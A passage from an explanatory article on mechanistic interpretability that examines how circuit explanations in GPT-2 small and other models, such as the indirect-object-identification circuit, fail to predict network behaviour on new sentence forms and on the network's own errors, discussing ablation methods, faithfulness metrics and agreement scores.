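# Mechanistic circuit explanations that fail to predict network behavior

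## What a circuit explanation is and what it could predict

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values automatically, adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. The engineers who built a network can therefore list every parameter and still not know what procedure the parameters together implement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this the interpretability gap.

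Much of the research aims to find circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for one behavior, such as adding two numbers or completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers usually add an algorithmic description, which states in words or formulas the procedure the circuit carries out. In several of the best-documented cases, the circuit and its description failed to predict what the network would do with an input nobody had tried, although someone who had both might expect them to.

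The failures matter in practice because researchers look inside AI systems partly to learn how they will behave in untested situations. They also bear on an old dispute in the philosophy of science over the symmetry thesis, which holds that an adequate explanation of an event could have been used to predict it, and vice versa.

### The parts of a transformer

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the type of network behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in a text and scores every possible continuation. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers.

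That list is the start of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps at each token's position. The network then runs through a series of layers, whose components each compute something from the current total and add the result to it. The final total therefore equals the starting numbers plus everything the components added (leaving aside a rescaling step between layers). This additive structure makes it reasonable to ask how much a single component contributed.

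The components are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head copies information from some positions in the text to others. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear transformation to the numbers at each position separately. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, or 144 heads in all.

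After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Researchers often look only at the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. When the difference is zero, the two answers are equally probable, and each additional unit multiplies the odds in favor of the correct answer by about 2.7. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) reports an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on sentences in which, for example, John gives something to Mary and the text stops just before her name. On a single sentence, a difference of that size would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". A negative difference means that the network gives the wrong name the higher score, which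 is a model error.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers choose a behavior and a set of inputs that elicit it. They run the network on one of these inputs, then run it again with one component's output replaced and everything downstream recomputed, and measure how much the logit difference changes. If it drops sharply, the component matters to the behavior.

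Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that should carry no information about the answer. That value can be zero, the output's average over many inputs (mean ablation), or the output on some other input (resample ablation). Researchers also use the term "patching" for substituting a value from another run. Path patching makes the replacement only along chosen connections, which isolates the influence of one component on another.

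Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging each head's output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average removes the information about which name is right but keeps the information that a name comes next. Zero ablation would remove both. Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, conclude that the two methods in effect set different tasks, with zero ablation suited to finding the components that make the model predict a name and mean ablation suited to finding those that choose which name. A circuit's test score therefore means little unless the reader knows which ablation method was used.

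Wang and colleagues built their circuit by working backwards from the logits. They found the heads with the largest direct effect on the output, then the heads that influenced those, and continued until they had 26 attention heads. Automated methods work similarly. Barez and colleagues describe one, ACDC, which goes through the network from output to input and deletes any connection whose replacement changes the score by less than a set threshold.

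What remains is a subgraph, and the usual test of it is faithfulness: how closely the circuit, with the rest of the network ablated, matches the full network on the chosen measure. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, give the common normalized formula:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure, typically the average logit difference over a set of inputs. N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If m is 4.0 for the full network, 0.5 for the fully ablated network and 3.3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. The circuit recovers 80% of the difference in m between the fully ablated network and the full one.

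The target score is 1, and scores above that are not better. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for two kinds of garden-path sentence, whose opening words invite a wrong reading. One circuit scored 0.20. The other scored 3.48, meaning that on its own it favored one continuation over the other far more strongly than the full network did. Normalization methods also vary. Wang and colleagues took the raw difference between network and circuit, 0.46 on their task, and expressed it as 13% of the network's 3.56. The 87% often quoted for their circuit is the remainder.

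*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether any subgraph could score as well as a circuit by comparing each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit ranked at the top. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, but not how much the intact network depends on it, since other components may compensate when the circuit is removed. Researchers therefore also ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the network alone. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits are rarely small, sufficient and necessary all at once, and that a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behavior.

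### The subgraph and the algorithmic description

People use "explanation" for two different products of circuit research. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) divides the research into two stages, identifying a minimal part of the network that drives the behavior and giving that part an algorithmic interpretation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls the two components of an explanation the "where" and the "what".

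A computer can run the subgraph on an input and get logits, as it can with the full network. The subgraph's output can serve as a forecast of the network's output, but the forecast is of little use because anyone who can run the subgraph can also run the network. The algorithmic description for the GPT-2 name circuit has three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs more than once, and output the name that is left. A reader can apply these steps to a new sentence in a few seconds without a computer. If circuit research is to help people predict what networks will do, most of that help will have to come from descriptions like this one.

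The faithfulness formula depends on the subgraph but not on the description of it, so a circuit can score close to 1 even when its description is wrong. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One task was XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found many subgraphs that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. For a single subgraph, they also found many incompatible accounts of which logical steps it carried out, each consistent with its internal activity. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the rival accounts all predict the same outputs. A language model has far more possible inputs than researchers test, so two descriptions that agree on every test sentence may predict different outputs for the next one.

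Agreement in outputs is even weaker evidence when there are few outputs to compare. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) calls a match in outputs "only a crude surrogate" for a match in the underlying algorithm. Its example is a circuit of ten connections that computes quite a different function from the network's but happens to match it on the one input studied.

In GPT-2 small itself, the subgraph has also succeeded where the description failed. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested sentences that repeat both names. Under the three-step description, both names would be discarded, leaving no answer. But the subgraph favored the right name by an average logit difference of 2.72, more than the 2.12 of the full network it was supposed to represent.

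### Four things one might forecast

Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose testing any hypothesis about a network by whether it makes good predictions about the network's behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, go further and count an explanation as valid only if it yields testable predictions. Neither criterion specifies what an explanation should predict before the network runs. There are at least four candidates, and an explanation can predict one correctly but fail to predict another.

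A circuit explanation could predict the effect of intervening on a component. If certain heads copy the right name to the output, then disabling them should ruin the network's performance. Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads to which they had assigned this job, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which had mostly not played that role before, took over the copying. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then ran a more systematic test in which they removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full network and compared the two. The results stayed close when they chose heads at random or removed a whole class at a time, but when a search procedure picked heads to maximize the disagreement, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the network's original logit difference.

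A second possible target is average performance on in-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of the kind that researchers used to find the circuit. Faithfulness measures this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish how well an explanation fits data its makers already had from how well it predicts data they could not have seen, and only the second is forecasting in a strict sense. Some benchmarks enforce this distinction. For example, the private test set that Mueller and colleagues built for the name task uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, although its sentences have the same form.

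A circuit that matches a network's average output may not match its output on a particular input. For example, a network might have logit differences of 5, 5 and −1 on three sentences, getting the third one wrong. A circuit that gives 3 on every sentence has the same average, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1 if the fully ablated network scores zero. Yet it is off by 2 on each of the first two sentences, and on the third it picks the right name where the network picks the wrong one. Drawing on work by Miller and colleagues, Sharkey and colleagues note that the performance of real circuits varies widely between inputs within a single task, which implies that a circuit may approximate the average well and any individual case badly.

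Forecasts about single inputs may also be too easy. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, so someone who knows nothing about the circuit can be correct 99.3% of the time by always forecasting the right name. Barez and colleagues account for this with a measure called explanation utility, which is the share of correct forecasts people make with the explanation minus the share they make without it. If the question is only which name the model prefers, an explanation could improve on always forecasting the right name by at most 0.7 percentage points on these sentences. The circuit can be shown to be useful only on the model's errors, on finer questions such as the size of the logit difference, or on other kinds of input.

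The predictions with the most practical value are about how a network will behave on new kinds of input, called out-of-distribution inputs. Researchers have also given such predictions as a reason for doing this work. Wang and colleagues write, "By understanding underlying mechanisms, we can better predict out-of-distribution behavior." Sharkey and colleagues call accurate prediction in new situations difficult, and "arguably impossible", without understanding a model's internals. They hope such understanding will let researchers predict when a model with a hidden flaw would misbehave, even if no test has triggered the flaw.

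Wang and colleagues support their sentence with a single reference, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), by Mu and Andreas, which studied individual neurons rather than circuits. Mu and Andreas wrote short logical descriptions of what neurons in an image classifier respond to, and picked out neurons whose descriptions mixed unrelated things or rested on accidental correlations. They then pasted new elements into pictures to exploit these quirks, and the classifier's answers changed as the descriptions implied. Some of the altered pictures had the same effect on other networks trained on the same dataset. This is evidence that people can use a description of a network's internals to find inputs on which it fails. But Mu and Andreas chose the neurons and built the pictures to suit them, so their success doesn't show how often predictions for arbitrary new inputs would be correct.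 To measure that, researchers would have to fix the description of a circuit, use it to predict the network's answers on inputs of a form that played no part in finding the circuit, and record those predictions before running the network.

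## The GPT-2 circuit for completing names, tested on sentences that repeat both names

The name circuit in GPT-2 small comes closer than most to allowing such a test. Wang and colleagues published a description of it that anyone can apply by hand, and they also ran the network on sentences of a form they had not used to find the circuit. The task is called indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", the subject, which has already appeared twice. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates like this one, using 100 first names and short lists of places and objects.

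### How the circuit arrives at "Mary"

The 26 heads fall into seven classes, and each class acts at a particular word. The circuit detects the repetition at the second "John". Three duplicate-token heads attend from there back to the first "John". Four induction heads get the same information indirectly. Two previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went". Induction heads are common in language models. They usually continue a repeated sequence by raising the score of "B" after "A B" and then another "A", but in this circuit they detect the repeated name.

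The other heads act at the last word, "to", where the network must produce an answer. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) direct about half of their attention to the second "John" and copy information from it to the end of the sentence. Their output makes the three name-mover heads attend less to either "John", so these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Wang and colleagues checked the copying separately by calculating what each name mover would write if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

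Two negative name movers instead lower the score of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge, which would reduce the penalty in training when the network is wrong. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small only on the name task, where the indirect object is always the right answer and hedging should have little use. The negative heads still grew stronger, so their purpose remains unclear. The remaining eight heads are backups that take over the copying when researchers ablate the name movers.

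In the three-step description, the duplicate-token and induction heads find the name that occurs more than once, the S-inhibition heads discard it, and the name movers output the remaining name. This description omits the negative and backup heads. It also omits the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running in all their tests of the circuit. When they ablated every MLP layer except the first, the network preferred the wrong name by 1.1.

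### What the S-inhibition heads pass on

The description treats discarding the repeated name as a single step, but the S-inhibition heads carry two signals. One identifies the repeated name, and the other indicates where it first appeared in the sentence. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by running the network on altered sentences and inserting the S-inhibition heads' output from those runs into the run on the original sentence.

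When the altered sentence had random names in the same places, only the position signal was still correct, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause had a larger effect. "John" was still the repeated name, but the position signal now pointed to the place where "Mary" stood in the original, and the network preferred "John" by 0.99. With both signals reversed it preferred "John" by 3.16. A simple formula fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

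logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 when it is the original and −1 when it is reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. The formula shows that the circuit relies more on where the repeated name appeared than on which name it was, but Wang and colleagues fitted it to results they already had, so it did not predict them.

They could not determine what the position signal consists of and called this one of the most interesting questions left open. They guessed that it was the distance between the two occurrences of the name. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reached a different answer using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a component's output into parts, many of which respond to something a person can name. The parts that mattered most in this task responded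 to a repeated name that had earlier appeared just before or just after the word "and".

The researchers then tested this idea without the autoencoder. They replaced the output of two attention layers at the second "John" with the output from a very different sentence. That sentence had other names and extra text, both at the start and between the two uses of the repeated name, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The network kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against zero ablation. When they instead used the original sentence with "alongside" in place of "and", the network kept 43%.

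All 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates join the names with "and", so they had no occasion to notice this. Someone who knew only the three-step description would predict the same result for "Mary alongside John" as for "Mary and John". The later finding is a reason to expect a weaker preference for the right name with "alongside", but the experiment replaced internal outputs and did not measure how the network does on such sentences.

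### Backup heads and the completeness test

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, backup heads limited the damage to 5%. They found these backups by looking for heads that directly affected the output after the ablation, and took the eight strongest that did not already belong to another class, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second. They suggested dropout as a possible cause of the backups. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

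A search that ablates one head at a time will tend to miss backup heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect measured for a single head includes an interaction with the state of the rest of the network. For the backups, this interaction is negative and hides most of their importance while the name movers are running. Because of such interactions, scores for single heads don't add up to the effect of ablating several together. Ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit reduced it by about 4.7. The drop was larger when the other 118 heads were left running, so on balance those heads must have shifted the logit difference toward the wrong name.

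Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a new explanation of the backups. They paired sentences that differ only in that the two names are swapped. In each pair, they moved the output of two name movers in steps from its normal value toward its value on the other sentence. Halfway along, the two heads favor neither name. This change can affect the circuit's ten heads in later layers. For seven of them, the contribution to the right name rose along a nearly straight line as the name movers' signal weakened.

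The undisturbed network lies on the line, which suggests that the name movers' signal always suppresses these heads' contribution and that ablation removes this suppression, rather than that the heads are backups that activate only after a failure. One of the negative name movers responded most strongly. Its contribution rose by about 0.89 when the signal was removed, seven times as much as the next head's. Two heads labeled as backups showed no measurable response, but Ahmad and colleagues disturbed only two of the three name movers.

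This account did correctly predict the effects of interventions. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to measurements at three signal strengths, then measured two others, and the results typically fell within a quarter of a standard error of the line. However, the new strengths lay between the old ones, and they acknowledge that other smooth curves might have predicted the results equally well.

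Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it stays close to the full network when the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit was not complete even with the backups added. Removing certain sets of heads, which mixed several classes, produced gaps of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full network. One set consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers could not say what the circuit lacked.

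Measuring faithfulness, or how closely a circuit's average logit difference matches the network's, would not have revealed the problem. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the network's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, even though it failed completeness tests that the full circuit passed.

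### Sentences that repeat both names

In all the sentences so far, only one name occurs more than once. Both names occur twice in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". A person would still answer "Mary", but the three steps discard both names and leave nothing to output.

Wang and colleagues reasoned that, since the circuit tells the two names apart by detecting which one is repeated, repeating the other name as well should confuse the network. To test this, they inserted a short sentence about the indirect object between the two clauses. To check whether extra text alone causes errors, they also made a control version with the same short sentence about the subject, so that "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once. According to the circuit description, the network should still complete the control correctly, since "Mary" is still the only name that occurs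 once.

| Sentences | Forecast from the three steps | Average logit difference | Network prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | right name | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about the subject | right name | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about the indirect object | no name left | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The effect was in the predicted direction. Errors became more than 30 times as common when the extra sentence repeated the indirect object, and slightly less common when it repeated the subject. The network therefore uses repetition to choose between the names, and knowing the circuit led the researchers to an input that exploits this. Wang and colleagues add that the sentences are so simple that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort. This makes the result weak evidence that the circuit was needed.

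The size of the effect fits the description less well. If the network discarded both names, it would have no basis for preferring either, so the logit difference should be near zero and the network should choose the wrong name about half the time. It chose the right name in 76.6% of these sentences. A logit difference of 1.23 makes "Mary" about 3.4 times as probable as "John", down from about 35 times in ordinary sentences. Someone who knew nothing about the circuit and always guessed the right name would have predicted the network's choices better than someone using the description, which favors neither name.

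Wang and colleagues also describe the task as choosing the name that is not the subject of the last clause. This rule and the three-step rule always give the same answer on ordinary sentences, so those sentences cannot show which is closer to what the network does. The rules differ on the new sentences, but neither matches the network's behavior. The subject rule always predicts "Mary", which is wrong for nearly a quarter of the sentences, and the three-step rule predicts no name.

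Part of the discrepancy arises because in the three-step description a name is either discarded or kept, while in the network the S-inhibition heads reduce attention to a name by some amount. If they reduce attention to both names, the answer depends on which reduction is larger. Wang and colleagues noticed that on these sentences the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". They point out that this never happens in ordinary sentences, so their analysis doesn't cover it.

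Their formula for the two signals also fails when extended to this case. If the second "Mary" sent signals as strong as those from the second "John", the position terms and the name terms would each cancel, and the formula would give a logit difference of zero. The observed 1.23 must come from some asymmetry between the names that neither the formula nor the three steps include. For example, the second "John" is closer to the end of the sentence and is the subject of the clause that the network has to complete. Wang and colleagues' results don't show whether either fact matters.

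### Why the isolated circuit outscored the network

Nainani and colleagues returned to these sentences in 2024. They compared the original circuit, with the rest of GPT-2 small ablated, to the full network on three kinds of input: ordinary sentences, a double variant in which the indirect object occurs twice, and a triple variant in which it occurs three times. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full network's.

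On ordinary sentences the score was 0.895, close to the 87% that Wang and colleagues had found. It rose to 1.285 on the double variant and 2.586 on the triple variant, so in both cases the logit difference in favor of the right name was larger in the isolated circuit than in the full network. On the double variant, the logit differences were 2.72 in the circuit and 2.12 in the network, which correspond to odds for the right name of about 15 to 1 and 8 to 1.

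Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's high scores to the ablation itself rather than to unexpected robustness. They call the effect S2 hacking, where S2 is the field's label for the second occurrence of the subject. Wang and colleagues define a circuit by its heads and the word at which each head is active. Their circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", because no other name repeats in ordinary sentences. When researchers isolate the circuit, mean ablation overwrites the output of those heads at every other word, including the second "Mary".

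The isolated circuit therefore never forms a signal that "Mary" is repeated. Its S-inhibition heads receive a repetition signal only for "John", and the name movers attend to "Mary" much as they would in an ordinary sentence. In the full network, heads detect both repetitions, and the preference for the right name weakens. This also fits the rise from 1.285 to 2.586, because each added "Mary" gives the full network more conflicting information that the isolated circuit does not register.

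The isolated circuit therefore gave the right answer with too much confidence and for a reason that does not apply to the full network. The network somehow overcomes a conflict between the two repeated names that never arises in the circuit. If Nainani and colleagues had checked only whether the circuit chose the right name, they could have mistaken its success on the double variant for an explanation of the network's success.

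An explanation stated in terms of particular positions in a template has no fixed meaning for a sentence that doesn't fit the template. Wang and colleagues defined the circuit for sentences that contain no second "Mary", so their definition doesn't settle which heads should stay active at that word, and one could object that this makes the test unfair. Letting the duplicate-token and induction heads run wherever a name repeats would be in the spirit of the original account and would probably restore the conflict. But that would add a rule to the explanation to get a forecast, and a different rule would give a different forecast.

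### The heads carry over better than the description

Nainani and colleagues themselves draw a more favorable conclusion, that the original circuit generalizes surprisingly well beyond the sentences it came from. Their evidence comes from searching for circuits from scratch on the double and triple variants. The circuits they found used every head of the original one and most of the same connections, with an overlap of 92% for the double variant and 85% for the triple. The network evidently does not switch to a separate circuit when both names repeat.

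Work on other tasks supports them. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found the same kinds of heads in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the network. However, the negative name mover in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second occurrence of the subject, so it helps the network by lowering the score of the wrong name. The paper also studied a task in which the network reads a list of colored objects and gives the color of one. Of the 32 heads that mattered most in that task, 25 also belonged to the circuit for names.

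Merullo and colleagues then used the name circuit to predict the effect of an intervention. GPT-2 medium chose the right color only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colors instead of concentrating it on the wrong ones. If these heads do the same job in both tasks, making them act as they do in the name task should raise accuracy. When four heads were adjusted this way, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as the researchers had predicted from the name circuit. This is better evidence of understanding than the overlap figures, because the prediction could easily have failed.

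The favorable evidence is about which heads take part and how each affects the next. These findings held up when the sentences changed and even when the task changed. Predicting the network's answer also requires knowing how strongly the heads act when their inputs conflict, which the overlap figures don't measure. Two circuits can share every head even when the network answers one kind of sentence correctly 99% of the time and another 77% of the time.

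The 2024 results therefore support both readings, depending on what the explanation is for. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads are a good starting point for a researcher deciding which parts of GPT-2 small to study when both names repeat. The circuit also implies that failures should become more common on such sentences, but a user would have had to run the network to find out how much more common.

The network also makes mistakes on ordinary sentences, where the three steps always predict the right name. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) counted 640 such errors in 60,000 prompts and examined whether the circuit reproduces them.

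## Circuits that match a model's correct answers but not its mistakes

A circuit's output can also differ from its network's on sentences that the network completes correctly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched ordinary inputs from three tasks for those on which the two outputs differ most.

One was the name task. In another, from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), GPT-2 small must complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with any two-digit number above 32. In the third, a network reads a Python function's list of arguments and an unfinished docstring, the note that describes the function and its arguments, and must name the next argument. A small transformer with four layers of attention heads and no MLP layers can often do this, and its published circuit has eight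 heads.

### The worst cases among ordinary inputs

For each input, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso compared the probabilities that the network and the circuit gave to every token in the vocabulary. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

divergence = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

where p(t) is the network's probability for token t, q(t) is the circuit's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two agree exactly. With natural logarithms, a network that was certain of "Mary" would diverge by 5.15 from a circuit that gave "Mary" a probability of 0.6%.

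The researchers used resample ablation, taking replacement values from a second, corrupted input. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, making a million pairs. Earlier tests of the name circuit had changed only the names in the corrupted sentence, but in the main experiment the place and the object could differ too. They also ran a version with the original, matched pairing.

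| Circuit | Mean, any pairing | Worst, any pairing | Mean, matched | Worst, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Most of the average divergence on names therefore comes from the pairing. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the looser pairing by arguing that the published explanation gives the place and object no role, so changing them elsewhere in the network should do no harm. The harm it does counts against the explanation, but it doesn't show that the circuit fails under the conditions its discoverers specified. The worst cases are better evidence of that failure because they remain severe with matched pairing, where the worst name pair lies more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

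The sentences look ordinary. The circuit diverged most from the network on "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The network's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the corrupted sentence.

Kisses and necklaces are only two of the eight objects in the dataset, but they appear in six of the ten worst name pairs. This count exaggerates the pattern, because four of the six pairs share one sentence, in which Justin gives Erica a kiss, and the other four of the ten all involve a basketball. But with matched pairing, the ten worst sentences are all different, and seven involve a kiss or a necklace. In all ten, the network predicts the right name and the circuit predicts the giver's name. The researchers speculate that some components outside the circuit activate only when a sentence mentions something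 romantic, but they did not look for them.

In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted function, which has an argument called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top answer was "file", a word that did not occur in the function being documented. Components outside the circuit evidently influence the answer strongly, at least when they carry information about the wrong function.

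### A circuit that held up, on a task without errors

The greater-than circuit did much better. It diverged most from the network on pairs that combined a late starting year, such as 1694, with a corrupted year ending in 01. This is expected, because only 95 to 99 are valid after 94, while almost any number is valid after 01. Even in the ten worst pairs, the circuit and the network had the same top answer.

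In this circuit, attention heads copy the starting year to the end of the sentence, where the last four MLP layers raise the probability of later years. Hanna and colleagues measured performance as the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. The full network scored 81.7% and the isolated circuit 72.7%.

The network's top answer was valid on every sentence tested, so there were no errors for the circuit to reproduce. Predicting that the network would always choose a valid year would have been correct every time too. The algorithmic description also doesn't specify which valid year the network will rank first, and the circuit can rank a different one first. After "The sanctions lasted from the year 1520 to 15", the network's top answer is 30 and the circuit's is 21.

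Errors appear when the wording changes, and the circuit accounts for some of them. When a prompt gives the year a war ended and the next word should be the year it started, GPT-2 small still assigns higher probability to later years. Hanna and colleagues found that the same circuit was active in this case. But when they gave the network "17YY is smaller than 17", with various digits for YY, it repeated those digits and relied on a different set of components. The description is correct about what happens when the circuit is active, but it includes no rule for when that will be, so the researchers had to run the network to find out.

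### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, published in September 2026, Zhang, Geng and colleagues studied errors on ordinary inputs. They sorted prompts by whether the full network answered correctly, then measured how often a circuit gave the same answer as the network in each group. This gives two scores, correct agreement and error agreement, the second of which counts only identical wrong answers. In the name task, the researchers compared only the logits of the two names in the sentence, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error has chosen the right name.

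GPT-2 small made 884 errors on the 100,000 test prompts. The circuits tested were Wang and colleagues' circuit and three found by automated methods: ACDC; EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of every connection and keeps those with the largest effects; and Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep. All three methods selected circuits to match the network's full output probabilities, with no special reward for correct answers.

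The table shows results under mean ablation. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures, and the last row shows the results of always predicting the correct name, without using the circuits.

| Forecast from | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
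| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |
| "The network will be right" | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

The network answers 99,116 of 100,000 prompts correctly. Wang and colleagues' circuit matches the network's answer on 99.5% of these, or about 98,620, and on 15.2% of the 884 errors, or about 134, for a total of about 98,750. The rule matches the network on 99,116 prompts, so it predicts the network's choices slightly better than the circuit does.

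This circuit is excellent by the usual test, with a normalized faithfulness of 0.956, but it gave the right name in 85% of the cases where GPT-2 small gave a wrong one. Someone using the circuit to find out why the network made a particular error would therefore usually find that the circuit doesn't reproduce it.

These scores depend on the ablation method. Under resample ablation, error agreement for Wang and colleagues' circuit rises to 40.6%, but correct agreement falls to 91.2%, so overall agreement falls. The researchers also tried optimal ablation, which replaces missing components with constants trained to make the circuit's output resemble the network's. With these constants, the EAP-IG circuit agrees with the network on about 99.3% of all prompts, by the same calculation. That is the best result among the twelve combinations of circuit and ablation, and about 0.2 percentage points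 better than the rule.

### Tasks on which networks err more often

The docstring network got 3,536 of 10,000 prompts wrong, so always predicting that it will succeed would be right only 64.6% of the time. The published eight-head circuit does slightly worse under mean ablation. It agrees with the network on 77.1% of the prompts the network gets right and 35.8% of those it gets wrong, or about 62.5% overall.

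An EAP-IG circuit for the same task reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers under mean ablation, so it did no worse on errors. Under optimal ablation, it reproduced 60.0% of errors and 89.9% of correct answers, or about 79% overall, well above the rule. Resample ablation narrows the published circuit's gap from 41 points to 8, but mainly because agreement on correct answers drops to 47.2%.

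Zhang and colleagues also tested larger models on multiple-choice science questions and subtraction from Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark. One model, Gemma 2, got 38.4% of the harder science questions wrong in the data used to find its circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct test answers and 54.4% of its errors. Its overall agreement with the model was about 70%, compared with about 60% for always predicting a correct answer. The circuit still matched correct answers more often than errors, even though errors were common in the data used to find it. The rarity of errors in the name task therefore can't be the only reason that circuits miss them.

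The researchers tried giving errors more weight when they searched for a name circuit with ACDC. When errors made up half of the total weight, the circuit's agreement with the model's errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but its agreement with the model's correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the test set's error rate, the circuit would match about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts and about 7,600 fewer correct answers.

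Another possible explanation is that the network makes its errors by small margins. If its logit for "John" is only slightly higher than its logit for "Mary", a small discrepancy in the circuit's logits can reverse the choice. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers that the network had given by nearly the same margin. If small margins were the whole explanation, a circuit would fail to reproduce the errors and the correct answers in these pairs at similar rates.

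In some settings, matching correct answers to errors removes the gap in how often a circuit reproduces them. For Llama 3.1 on the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the matched ones, compared with 54.9% of errors. Matching changes little for Wang and colleagues' circuit, which kept 94.9% of the close correct answers and 14.8% of the close errors under mean ablation. Random discrepancies would not produce so large a difference, so the isolated circuit must be biased toward the right name.

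*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traces most extremely bad faithfulness scores on single inputs to division by a number near zero, which happens when the input barely changes the network's output. Agreement and Kullback–Leibler divergence don't involve that division, so the failures described here have some other cause.

### Restoring the missing errors

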